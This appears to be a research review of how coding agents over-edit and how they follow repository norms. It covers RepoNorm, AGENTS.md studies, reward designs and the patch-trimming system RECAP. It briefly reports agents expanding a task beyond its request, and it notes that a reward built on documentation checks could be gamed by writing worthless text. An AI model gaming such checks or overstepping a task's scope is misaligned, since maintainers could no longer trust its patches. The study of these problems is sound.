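A score of 0 means the two patches are the same length, and 1 means the agent's is twice as long. The researchers tried four ways of building the document. The agent either worked through the past changes in sequence, revising one document as it went, or studied them in parallel and merged the lessons afterward. It also learned either from all 24 changes or only from those in the same category as the test task, such as testing or concurrency.

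| How the agent learned | File overlap with document | File overlap without | Excess lines with document | Excess lines without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In sequence, all changes | 80% | 61% | 0.69 | 1.59 |
| In parallel, same category | 80% | 68% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| In parallel, all changes | 81% | 72% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| In sequence, same category | 71% | 71% | 1.22 | 1.13 |

The first row has the largest gains. For a change that took the developer 100 lines, an excess of 0.69 means a patch of 169 lines and an excess of 1.59 means one of 259. The agent also used 21% fewer tool calls, averaging 56.8 instead of 71.9. Nobody had rewarded it for writing less, so the reduction in patch length gives some support to the idea that knowing a project makes patches smaller. The patches were still much longer than the developers' own.

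In the last row, the document did not help. File overlap stayed the same and the patches grew slightly longer. The agent without the document also won more often when two language models compared the patches in pairs.

The results without a document also varied, even though that agent used the same model and tools on the same seven tasks in every row. Its file overlap ranged from 61% to 72% and its excess lines from 0.88 to 1.59, probably mostly because of chance. The agent without a document did worst in the row with the largest gains, so that row probably overstates the benefit. The benefit is smaller when averaged over all four rows, where file overlap is 78% with a document and 68% without, and excess lines are 0.83 with a document and 1.17 without.

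The agent seems to have learned more from the document about where to work and what to reuse than about how the code should look. When it learned in parallel from changes in the same category, the judges preferred its logic in 50% of comparisons, against 25% for the agent without a document. It also won more often on avoiding redundant code (54% to 41%), but lost on code style (27% to 38%). On a task to fix a bug in a random-number generator shared by several processes, the agent with the document edited the right file, while the other changed an unrelated module. On another task, both found the bug, but the agent with the document kept a needless defensive check.

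*Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* reports a similar benefit from a larger test, in which an agent running on the older model GPT-4o had to find the files that needed changing. The researchers let it search 7,000 past commits and read summaries of the 200 most frequently edited files. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks for which its top five guesses included every file it needed rose from 71.6% to 76.5%. But in a group of repositories with fewer than 10,000 commits each, the share fell from 67.4% to 54.3%, so learning from history may work badly in young projects, where an agent has few past changes to study.

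Seven tasks from one repository can't show that Li and colleagues' method works in general, especially since domain experts had reviewed every commit in that repository. Their measures also compare patches with the developer's change, for example by the files edited and the length of the patch, but don't test whether the code works.

### Writing norms down and checking them

RepoNorm, the system by He and colleagues, writes down a project's norms before anyone gives the agent a task, so the same set can serve many tasks. In symbols, a norm is

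n = (r, s, c, e),

where *r* is the rule, *s* its scope (the files it governs), *c* the condition that triggers it and *e* any exception.

RepoNorm finds some norms by reading a project's documents. A program collects contribution guides, settings and automated workflows, and a language model extracts possible norms from them. The program then checks that each piece of evidence appears in its source, and a separate model call checks that the evidence supports the norm's rule, scope and condition. For example, if a guide specifies pytest for new tests, a possible norm that requires pytest for all tests fails the second check, even though its quotation is genuine. RepoNorm also cannot treat a command as required across the whole repository merely because one workflow uses it.

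Other norms appear only in the code. To find these, a model describes what individual functions do and proposes a pattern. A program then lists the code the pattern might apply to, and RepoNorm inspects all of it or a sample. Each inspected piece supports the pattern, contradicts it, falls outside it or is unclear.

RepoNorm inferred a norm for Jinja's filters from how they treat an empty sequence. Because `first` and `random` treat it alike, the model initially hypothesized that every filter that reduces a sequence to one value does the same. `sum` and `join` were counterexamples, so it narrowed the rule to filters that pick an element and checked again. It did not treat `min` and `max` as independent evidence, because they share a helper function.

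RepoNorm then runs a final check on norms from both documents and code. A program settles the simple cases. For the rest, a model weighs the evidence without seeing the earlier check's overall conclusion, which might bias it. RepoNorm can search the project's history to answer a specific question, such as whether a behavior survived a reorganization of the code, but history alone can't decide the outcome. RepoNorm rejects a norm only when evidence in the current code contradicts the rule itself. If only the scope or a condition is in doubt, it sets the norm aside for review.

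By default, the agent receives only the accepted norms. RepoNorm labels each as a requirement, a recommendation or a practice observed in the code, and links it to the evidence for it. The agent still has to choose what to read and decide which norms apply.

### How much written norms helped

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects, including Jinja and Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. In each task, an agent had to add one feature. With help from language models, the researchers compiled 160 reference norms without looking at the norms RepoNorm had found. On average, about eight or nine norms applied to each task.

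Automated checks ran the code, used formatting and typing tools, and inspected the patch. A norm requiring new tests, for example, counted as satisfied only if the agent had added or modified tests and they ran successfully. If *Pᵢ* and *Fᵢ* are the numbers of applicable norms that the patch for task *i* satisfied and violated, and *N* is the number of tasks with at least one norm that the checks could decide, the norm compliance rate is

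NCR = (1/N) Σ Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Fᵢ).

Every task counts equally, no matter how many norms it has. If one patch satisfies three of four norms and another satisfies five of ten, the rate is the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%.

The researchers split the norms into two groups. Contribution norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs, code annotations, style and typing. Behavioral norms cover the program's runtime behavior, public functions, compatibility and dependencies. The table shows results for three inexpensive models, first without RepoNorm and then with it. The last column shows joint success, the researchers' term for the share of tasks on which a patch passed every functional test and satisfied every norm.

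| Model | Contribution norms | Behavioral norms | Functional tests passed | Joint success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% → 49.2% | 96.5% → 96.0% | 59.5% → 68.6% | 3.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% → 43.4% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 2.5% → 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% → 33.3% | 87.6% → 90.3% | 30.6% → 36.4% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

All three models complied with more contribution norms when they had RepoNorm. Compliance with behavioral norms did not clearly change, probably because it was already high. An agent often satisfies these norms by adding the feature without breaking anything. However, one patch for Tiktoken passed its tests but omitted a recovery step that the project used elsewhere.

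More patches also passed the functional tests, but these gains were not statistically significant. DeepSeek's gain came closest, with a *p*-value of 0.052, which rose to 0.575 after the researchers corrected for making 12 comparisons. Joint success remained rare. The best result was DeepSeek's 8.26%, or ten tasks out of 121, up from four. The measure is demanding, since one missing changelog entry is enough to fail a task, but a maintainer who insists on every rule would apply the same standard.

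He and colleagues also gave the agents documentation from CodeWiki, a system that generates descriptions of how a codebase works. With it, DeepSeek passed the tests on 66.9% of tasks, nearly as many as with RepoNorm, but satisfied only 34.8% of contribution norms, about the same as with no added guidance. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence for explicit norms, because more information about the project did not make the agent follow its rules. The agent needed to know which facts about the project placed requirements on its patch.

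RepoNorm also helped with norms that the task description did not mention, raising DeepSeek's compliance with them from 52.1% to 61.3%. These norms are a better test of whether an agent knows a project's conventions, since it can obey an instruction in its task without knowing anything about the project.

The agents improved even though RepoNorm had missed most of the relevant norms. Its accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 in the reference set and partly covered another 28. A system that found more norms might help more. When the researchers had a model accept more of the candidates set aside for review, full coverage rose to 84 norms, but the share of correct entries in a sample fell from 86% to 75%.

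These results come from small Python projects and one run per task. The documentation checks tested only whether the agent had changed the documentation, not whether the new text was accurate. In a separate check of the scoring, they missed all 39 patches with deliberately misleading documentation. But RepoNorm still had an advantage without the documentation norms, so that advantage doesn't depend on agents adding worthless text.

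### Do instruction files make agents better?

Most projects that guide agents do so through a file such as AGENTS.md, but the evidence that these files help agents complete tasks is weak. InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* (2026) describes how ETH Zurich researchers tested four agents on 138 tasks from lesser-known Python repositories. Each agent worked with no instruction file, a generated one, or one written by the project's developers. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 4%, while the generated files lowered it by 3%. Costs rose by more than 20% with generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files. In a later version of the paper, the team revised the gain from the developers' files down to 2.4% and found that neither kind of file had a statistically significant effect on success.

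*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness in a test on three Python repositories, but the test was too small to rule out gains of less than 10 to 15 percentage points. A skeptic might say that if the files make so little difference, teaching agents about each repository isn't worth the work.

But both studies measured success with tests, so a file that got an agent to write every required changelog entry would not change the success rate. The same research also suggests that agents do follow such files, which is encouraging for anyone who wants them to obey local rules. According to InfoQ, agents ran more tests, searched more of the code and made more quality checks when the files told them to. In the later version of the ETH Zurich study, agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01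 times when it didn't.

The researchers did not measure compliance with contribution norms, and some of the extra testing was unnecessary, so this finding doesn't prove that the files produced better patches. Much of the content was not norms. Many files describe the layout of the codebase, which did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. The researchers advise developers to write down only what an agent can't work out for itself, such as unusual tools or custom build commands. Someone who favors repository norms could accept that advice and add the rules that tests don't check.

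The evidence on efficiency is mixed. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, OpenAI's Codex recreated 124 merged pull requests from ten repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md file and once without. The file cut the median running time by 28.6%, from 98.6 seconds to 70.3, and the median number of output tokens by 16.6%. The median total number of tokens hardly changed, because Codex read far more text than it wrote.

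The choice of files and tasks may explain part of the disagreement. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* used only instruction files that described the project, its structure and its conventions, and only changes of at most 100 lines in five or fewer code files. It checked 50 of the results to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but did not test whether the code worked, so some of the time saved could have come from doing less. The content of a file also matters, because directions to the right folder can save an agent time, while an instruction to run every test takes extra time. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, supplying the guidance selectively led to fewer wasted runs of the full test suite but did not make the patches correct more often.

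RepoNorm made agents more expensive to run. Across the three models, they used about 34% more tokens and 25% more time than without added guidance. Generating each set of norms took another nine minutes on average, though a project can reuse the set until its code changes too much. Agents spent some of the extra effort reading the norms and probably some on tests and documentation they would otherwise have left out, which would be useful to maintainers.

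All of these experiments, including those on skill documents and RepoNorm, changed what the agent read, not the model's weights. The results support giving an agent a project's norms, but they don't show that training can teach an agent to find and follow them.

Agents apparently need training in applying a repository's norms as well as in finding them. When Yu and colleagues gave agents the design constraints that applied to each issue, the violation rate fell by at most 6.35 percentage points and stayed above 30%. A trainer could reward agents for following the norms by using automated checks like those that He and colleagues built, which the researchers used only for evaluation.

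## The case for small edits by default and local norms where they are known

On a view that combines parts of both arguments, an agent should make every change that the task or an applicable repository norm requires, and no others. In Jinja, the agent would write the changelog entry because the contribution guide requires one. It would leave out fifty lines of input checks because neither the task nor the project requires them.

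Neither a size penalty nor a norm compliance score would reward both of these choices. Making small edits and following local norms may conflict less than this suggests, since when Li and colleagues gave an agent a document of project lessons, it also wrote shorter patches.

### A different meaning of "minimal"

Goel and colleagues call a block of a patch necessary if undoing it makes a test fail. On the combined view, a block is also necessary if undoing it breaks a norm that applies to the change.

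The `parse_date` patch has four blocks: the fix, a type check, a renamed variable and a debugging message. Only the fix is needed to pass the tests. If the project requires every parsing function to log its input, the debugging message is also necessary, so two of the four blocks are justified. If the project also requires type checks in public functions, three are justified. The renamed variable is unnecessary in all three cases.

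Many of these requirements are missing from the task description. He et al. found 1,024 cases in their benchmark where a norm applied to a task, and in 670 of them the description did not explicitly state the norm. That is between five and six unstated norms per task, so an agent that treats the description as complete will miss requirements.

### What to do when preferences are unknown

The case for small edits by default rests on uncertainty. Suppose an agent is considering a change that the task doesn't mention, and there is a probability *p* that the maintainers want it. Leaving out a wanted change costs *a*, perhaps because a reviewer has to ask for it. Making an unwanted change costs *b*, because someone has to review it and it may break something. On average, the agent does better by making the change only if

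p × a > (1 − p) × b, which is the same as p > b / (a + b).

If an unwanted change does three times as much harm as a missing one, leaving the code alone is the better choice unless *p* exceeds 0.75, even if the maintainers don't particularly prefer short patches. If a missing change does more harm than an unwanted one, the same formula favors making the change.

But the agent can often find out what the maintainers want. With *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *p* = 0.5, leaving the change out has an expected loss of 0.5, so reading a contribution guide that settles the question is worthwhile if the effort counts for at most 0.5 on the same scale. Reading is worth much less when the agent is already nearly sure of the answer.

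AI safety researchers developed both halves of this argument before coding agents existed. A standard example was a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room because nobody told it to avoid the vase. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) proposed a penalty for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Like a preference for small edits, this penalty is a hedge against unknown preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) pointed out that the agent also has evidence about those preferences. If people have been using a room and the vase is still intact, they have probably been taking care not to break it. The paper's algorithm infers what people wanted from the state of their environment. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner et al.,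 2021) extended this algorithm and inferred skills for simulated robots from as little as one observed state.

The last two papers weren't about software, but a repository is much better evidence than a room because it keeps its earlier states, often with the reasons for each change, and may include written rules. It can still mislead an agent whose task is to change how the program behaves. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether agents can clarify a client's incomplete requirements. The agent's instructions describe existing behavior as "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants the new software to do.

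### Rewarding similarity to the accepted patch

One existing training method scores the size of a patch and its local style together. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on bug reports and the patches that developers merged to resolve them. The reward is

R = −1 if the answer has the wrong format, and otherwise R = similarity(model's patch, developer's patch).

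Python's `SequenceMatcher` scores the similarity of the two patches from 0 to 1. It doubles the number of characters in the stretches of text they share and divides by their combined length. The table gives scores for invented examples in which the developer's patch is 100 characters long.

| Model's patch | Characters shared | Combined length | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identical to the developer's | 100 | 200 | 1.00 |
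| Identical except for one wrong character | 99 | 200 | 0.99 |
| The developer's patch plus 100 extra characters | 100 | 300 | 0.67 |
| Half of the developer's patch | 50 | 150 | 0.67 |
| A correct fix written another way | 30 | 200 | 0.30 |

The reward falls when the model edits too much, leaves something out, or uses a variable name or helper function that the developer wouldn't have used. The trainer doesn't need to write down any norms or run any tests, so it can use an enormous amount of data. After filtering, Wei and colleagues had about 11 million pull requests, from which they selected suitable bug fixes. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which they believed was the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. That figure is based on passing tests, so it doesn't show whether the patches became smaller or closer to each project's style.

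The obvious objection, shown in the table's last row, is that a valid alternative fix earns 0.30, while a near copy with one wrong character, which may not work, earns 0.99. The accepted patch can also be wrong. Django's developers later reverted the `distinct()` patch they had accepted, and a model that copied it would have earned full marks. Such cases would matter little across many patches if answers closer to the developer's were usually better. That may be true of one-line bug fixes, but it becomes less plausible as the number of reasonable solutions grows.

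The reward also can't teach a model to look up a project's rules, because the model writes its patch from the bug report and the full text of some code files, without exploring the repository. If those files show a local convention, the model can learn to follow it. Otherwise it can only learn what accepted patches tend to look like across projects.

Wei and colleagues' early experiments also produced a form of over-editing. They showed the model only the files that the developer had changed, and it learned to edit every file it saw. They dealt with this by adding relevant files that the developer had left alone. Training on norms probably also needs to include some that don't apply to the task, because an agent that sees only applicable norms can't learn when to ignore one.

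### A reward that keeps the aims apart

A trainer could score the parts of the combined view separately. One possible reward, given here as an illustration and not as a tested design, is

R = t × (0.6 + 0.4n − 0.2u).

Here *t* is 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't, *n* is the share of applicable norm checks it passes (1 if no norms apply), and *u* is the share of its blocks that neither the tests nor the norms require. The table shows the results for a task with four applicable norms, as in the Jinja example.

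| Patch | n | u | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Follows all four norms, with nothing extra | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Lacks the changelog entry, with nothing extra | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Follows all four norms, but half its blocks are unneeded | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Lacks the changelog entry, and half its blocks are unneeded | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fails a test | any | any | 0.00 |

A working patch always earns at least 0.4, so this reward never ranks working code below broken code, whereas Zhu and colleagues' excess-distance reward can. It also gives a valid alternative fix full marks. But the weights are a matter of judgment. They penalize a missing changelog entry as much as a patch in which half the blocks are unneeded, and many maintainers would disagree with that.

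The term *t* requires a runnable copy of the repository with tests for the task, while *n* requires someone to list the norms that apply to each task and write a program to check each one. He and colleagues show that checking norms this way is feasible on a small scale. They tested their checks on 455 patches built for the purpose, of which 114 complied with the norms and 341 each broke a particular one. The checks never rejected a compliant patch and missed only the 39 violations that involved misleading documentation. That gap is tolerable in an evaluation but dangerous in a reward, because an agent could learn to earn the points by writing anything at all in the documentation.

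To calculate *u*, the trainer has to undo each block in turn and rerun the tests and the norm checks. A patch with ten blocks needs 11 runs, and 16 attempts of that size at one task need 176. Even then, a useful edit that no test or norm covers would count as unneeded.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell developers

Both companies publish prompting guides for people who build software with their models. The guides are mostly about using finished models rather than training them, but they show what each company wants from a coding agent and which habits it expects developers to correct.

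OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* comes close to the combined view. Under its sample instructions, the agent should "above all" write correct, high-quality code that completes the task. It should then reuse the repository's existing classes and methods where they preserve correctness, and keep any behavior that other code relies on unless the task requires a change. It should add tests only if the user asks for them, the repository requires them, or they would catch a specific regression that existing tests would miss. It should also not treat fewer lines or shorter names as simplicity, a mistake that a reward based only on patch length could encourage.

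Anthropic puts more emphasis on scope. Its *Prompting best practices* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to create extra files and unneeded abstractions, and offers a prompt that allows only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary." *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the newer model can also expand a task, and recommends telling it to deliver what the user asked for at the intended scope. On local norms, *Prompting best practices* compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the company works, and advises developers to explain precisely what they want.

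Some of Anthropic's sample wording could conflict with a project's norms. For example, a changelog entry may not seem "clearly necessary" when the user hasn't mentioned one. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, written for a model that now has two successors, includes an instruction that if the agent can just change the code, it should not use backward-compatibility shims, which keep old ways of calling a function working. This makes sense in a private application where the agent can update every caller. But the maintainers of a public library may have promised users that old calls will keep working, and in that case the project's norm should override the general instruction.

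None of these guides directly ranks small edits against matching the codebase. OpenAI's guide puts correctness and completeness above both, and Anthropic's samples mostly treat restraint as the default and leave the developer to supply conventions. An older guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, is firmer about conventions. Its sample prompt tells the agent to follow existing patterns, helpers, naming and formatting, and to explain any departure. It also tells the agent to fix root causes and keep behavior consistent across the application, which can make a patch larger.

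According to the same guide, OpenAI trained the model to closely follow the local instructions in AGENTS.md files, but the guide gives no details of the training and no measure of how well it worked. The software also gives the model these files automatically, so obeying them is easier than finding a rule in a contribution guide.

### Asking the user

If reading doesn't settle whether a norm applies, the agent can ask. It has to be selective, because a typical task in He and colleagues' benchmark has five or six unstated norms, and asking about each one would soon annoy the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 underspecified software tasks to identify which missing information most affects an agent's performance, and used rewards to train a model to ask better questions. According to the paper, excess questions can take up the user's time without improving the result, partly because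 they add irrelevant material to the agent's context.

An agent also has to notice that something is missing, or an instruction to ask when in doubt won't help. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested models on versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incomplete instructions and found that the models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. Both studies dealt with information needed to solve the task, so they don't show whether agents follow more contribution norms when they ask about them. The person who assigns the task may also not know the project's rules.

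OpenAI and Anthropic both advise agents to ask users questions only rarely. Anthropic suggests checking in only when different readings of a request would lead to materially different work. OpenAI reserves interruptions for cases such as a significant change of scope, an irreversible action or a decision the user has to make. Otherwise, OpenAI tells the agent in its guide to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. GPT-6.2 can also send the user a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

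An agent can handle most contribution norms by stating its assumptions. If it adds a changelog entry and mentions that it wasn't sure the project wanted one, a reviewer can delete the entry in seconds. But the agent should ask before changing what Jinja's `sum` filter returns, because existing templates may depend on the current behavior. Unstated guesses are a bigger problem in long tasks. As Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains, Claude has to act on its best guess about what the user wants whenever it meets an unknown, and more work brings more unknowns.

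### Who decides that a norm applies

The combined view's main weakness is that someone has to decide which norms apply and how strong the evidence for them must be. If the standard of evidence is too strict, the agent behaves like one trained only to make small edits, and if it is too loose, the agent can justify almost any extra change by pointing to a pattern somewhere in the code.

A task from Tiktoken shows how hard the decision can be. Tiktoken's encoder, written in Rust, can't accept text with certain malformed characters, so the main encoding function has a recovery step that catches the error, repairs the text and tries again. DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way of encoding text in chunks. It kept the recovery step in the existing path, as the task required, but didn't add it to the new one, and its patch passed all 18 functional checks. He and colleagues count this as a violation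 because they infer from the existing code and a comment in it that any new path to the same encoder needs the recovery step. The inference is reasonable, but an agent that accepted only written rules would not have made it.

They also found that accepting more of the doubtful candidates more than doubled the number of reference norms that RepoNorm fully covered, but lowered accuracy from 86% to 75%. Across 14 versions of the six projects, the number of accepted norms rose from 1,990 to 6,277, and the estimated number of wrong entries per version rose from about 20 to about 110. Some of those entries would still have given sound advice, because He and colleagues counted an entry as wrong if any detail was inaccurate.

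These figures imply that only about 70% of the added entries were correct. By the earlier formula, following a norm with a 70% chance of being right is worthwhile only if wrongly applying a norm does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as missing one. At 86%, the limit is about six times. Either level of confidence would be enough for a changelog entry, but perhaps neither would be for a norm that changes how a program behaves. It would therefore make sense to require stronger evidence for norms that could do more damage if wrong.

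People don't always agree about norms either. Two reviewers independently checked 140 of RepoNorm's entries against the repositories and agreed on 126 (90%). A project's maintainers have the best claim to settle such disagreements, and RepoNorm includes a web page where they can accept or reject individual norms. He et al. did not use this page in their coding experiments, so the experiments don't show how much of the maintainers' time it would take or whether it would improve the agents' patches.

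A fixed order of precedence can settle some conflicts. When two AGENTS.md files conflict, OpenAI's Codex gives priority to the one in the deeper folder. But that rule doesn't cover a user who asks for a change without tests in a project that requires them. Under the combined view, the agent should satisfy both the task and the norm, which is impossible here. The maintainers may refuse a patch without tests, but adding them would go against the user's instructions.

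## Are agents' patches larger than they need to be?

Training agents to prefer small edits is worthwhile only if they make many unneeded changes when working in whole repositories. Two studies from 2026 support different conclusions about whether they do. Luo and colleagues found that agents' successful patches were much larger than developers' patches, and trained a model to trim the agents' patches. Goel and colleagues also found that agents' patches were large, but most of the extra material was tests, and the agents' code was about as necessary as the developers' code.

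### What the extra lines contain

Luo and colleagues took patches by 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in November 2025. For each solved task, they divided the number of lines the system added or deleted by the number in the developer's patch, then averaged these ratios for each system. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did, on average. The median system changed 121.78% more lines, a little over twice as many, and its patches scored 43.99% higher on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through code.

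Goel and colleagues studied newer models, collecting 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, which is close to Luo and colleagues' figure. The ratio was 1.09 without test files, and 0.86 without test files, documentation and comments.

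The ratio falls so far partly because SWE-bench stores the developer's tests separately from the developer's fix. If an agent and a developer each fix a bug in five lines and add a 20-line test, the agent's patch has 25 lines and the developer's has five, so the agent seems to have written five times as much.

Tests explain less of Luo and colleagues' result. In the median system, only seven solved tasks included changes to tests or to scripts for reproducing the bug. One system, Trae, had none, and its patches still averaged 97.85% more changes than developers' patches. Some of this excess probably comes from averaging ratios. If a developer changes two lines in one task and 50 in another, and an agent changes eight and 50, the ratios are 4 and 1. The agent's patches are then 150% larger on average, although it changed only 12% more lines in total (58 versus 52). Goel and colleagues calculated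 their code ratio from totals, which gives tiny fixes less weight. The agents may also have improved, since many of the older systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Undoing one block at a time

Goel and colleagues mainly measured necessity precision for code, the share of a patch's code blocks that make a test fail when undone. On SWE-bench Verified, agents averaged 0.887 and developers 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did on the same tasks, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more.

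Patches with a single code block raise these averages. They score 1 automatically, because without that block there is no fix, and they make up half of the developers' patches. Among patches with several blocks, developers averaged 0.729 and agents about 0.75.

The researchers also sorted extra edits, their term for all the unneeded blocks plus all changes to tests, by type. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of extra edits were to tests, 21% to code and 13% to documentation. The tests may still have been useful, because SWE-bench resets the test files before it grades a patch, so undoing an agent's test can't affect the result.

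On DeepSWE, where the tasks are new features and patches have about six times as many blocks, 58% of extra edits were code and 26% were tests. Code necessity was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. No model did significantly better than the developers, and two did worse. About a fifth of the blocks in an average developer's patch also counted as unneeded, so DeepSWE's tests evidently don't cover everything a feature involves.

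Some models leave much more unneeded code than others with similar success rates. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified and left an average of 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. When Goel and colleagues ran a few of the models in other agent software, such as Claude Code, the models' necessity scores hardly changed. This suggests that the unneeded code comes mostly from the model rather than the agent software, so training might reduce it.

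On DeepSWE, though, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59). Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in patch size: the 12 best systems on their list averaged 223% more changes than developers, while the 12 worst averaged 118% more. A trainer who penalizes extra code should watch for a drop in the number of tasks solved, although neither result shows that the extra code helps agents solve them.

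Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified while making what they presented as the fix. They wrote only 154 (4%) while exploring, reproducing the bug or testing a guess. Telling agents to delete their scratch work would therefore remove very little of this code.

### When the tests don't cover a block

To find necessary blocks that the tests missed, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts, called probes, that ran the changed code on various inputs. They ran the probes on the agent's full patch, on the same patch with one block undone, and on the developer's patch. If undoing a block changed the output, and the developer's patch produced the same output as the agent's full patch, the block counted as necessary under this stricter check.

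The comparison between agents and developers depends on which standard is used:

| A code block is necessary if undoing it... | Agents | Developers | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| fails a test | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| fails a test or loses behavior that the developer's patch has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| fails a test or changes any behavior the probes detect | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

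Under the stricter check, in the second row, agents leave more unneeded code than developers, and the gap widens to −11.0 points on patches with at least two code blocks. But this check favors developers by design, because it compares every patch's behavior with that of the developer's patch. Any developer block with a visible effect therefore counts as necessary, which is why developers score the same in the last two rows. An agent's block counts only if it does what the developer's patch did, so sensible handling of an input that the developer ignored is marked as unneeded. The third check is too generous to agents because it counts every side effect as necessary. No single row is therefore enough to conclude that agents over-edit more or less than developers do.

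The researchers probed 3,559 agent-written code blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests. They found that 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or hiding an error on a nearby input, so a reviewer can't safely skip them. The other 11%, such as guards that repeat an earlier check, had no effect that the probes could detect.

In 1,263 cases (35.5%), the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, so those blocks were probably part of a proper fix that the tests missed. In another 1,586 cases (44.6%), the developer's patch behaved like the agent's patch without the block, so the agent had changed something that the developer had left alone. Adding the blocks with mixed results or a third kind of behavior brings the total to 1,888, or about 28 for every 100 patches. Training agents to prefer small edits could remove roughly that much unrequested behavior at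 most from bug fixes like these. That is enough to matter, but far less than one would expect from the line counts.

These figures depend on a language model's choice of inputs. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged 388 of the blocks and classified 81% as changing behavior, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Goel and colleagues have not yet had people judge which blocks a reviewer would want removed.

### Adding a model that trims patches

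RECAP, the patch-trimming system by Luo and colleagues, does not change the coding agent. Its refiner model reads the issue, the relevant code and the agent's patch, and writes a shorter version of the patch. It can reorganize code as well as delete it. In one example, it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks with a loop that did the same thing.

The researchers trained the refiner, a version of the open-weight model Qwen-3.5-27B, on 5,540 examples. In 1,227 of them, the input was a correct solution to a programming problem and the target was another that kept more of the original code. In 533, the input was a commit that mixed a bug fix with other maintenance, and the target was the fix alone. The other 3,780 came from SWE-bench tasks outside the test set. For most of these, GPT-5.2 created the input by padding a concise developer patch with needless helpers, special cases and comments,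 or by writing ten patches from scratch, of which the researchers kept the longest. The target was the developer's patch. In another 328, the input was already concise and the target was identical, so that the refiner would learn when to leave a patch alone.

Supervised fine-tuning alone made the refiner cut too much. Luo and colleagues tested it on patches by four systems, each of which had attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Before any training, the refiner's trimmed patches solved an average of 293 tasks. The average fell to 276 after fine-tuning and rose to 332 after direct preference optimization (DPO). The researchers say that DPO taught the model restraint. It isn't obvious why DPO would do this, since its rejected answers were longer than the developer's patch. Perhaps the model learned what a complete fix looks like, because the preferred answer was always one that developers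 had accepted.

The table shows the results when the refiner rewrote every patch without running any tests. Size is the average difference from the developer's patch.

| System | Size before | Size after | Solved before | Solved after | Fixes broken | Newly solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agentless | +18% | −10% | 254 | 258 | 27 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | +691% | +25% | 333 | 357 | 19 | 43 |
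| Moatless | +133% | +5% | 354 | 350 | 28 | 24 |
| OpenHands | +127% | −3% | 359 | 363 | 19 | 23 |

Across the four systems, the average excess fell from 242.14% to 4.24%, and only Moatless solved fewer tasks. The refiner broke 93 of the 1,300 working patches, about 7%, but the totals don't show this because it also repaired 121 that had failed. A team that had already checked a patch would care more about the breakages than the repairs.

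RECAP can also keep the original patch whenever the shorter one fails the tests. In this mode it can't lose a solved task. The four systems each gained between 23 and 42 solved tasks, and the average excess was 18.55%. However, the experiment used the benchmark's own tests, which check the requested fix, and an agent working on a new issue wouldn't normally have those.

Other ways of shrinking patches lost between 49 and 217 solved tasks per system. Atomizer, which splits a commit into single-purpose changes, lost the most because it often removed code that the fix needed. The other two, AdaPatcher and the edit-penalty method of Ke and colleagues, are trained to make small repairs to single functions. They had to write a fix from the issue and the code without seeing the agent's patch, so their losses probably reflect the difficulty of repository work for small models more than any harm from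 an edit penalty. A stronger agent trained with such a penalty might lose few tasks or none.

### Why asking works better on a single function

Adding one sentence to the prompt substantially reduced over-editing in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, but Luo and colleagues found no such benefit in repositories. Systems explicitly prompted for minimal patches averaged 209% more changes than developers, compared with 191% more for systems with no such instruction and 50% more for those with only implicit guidance.

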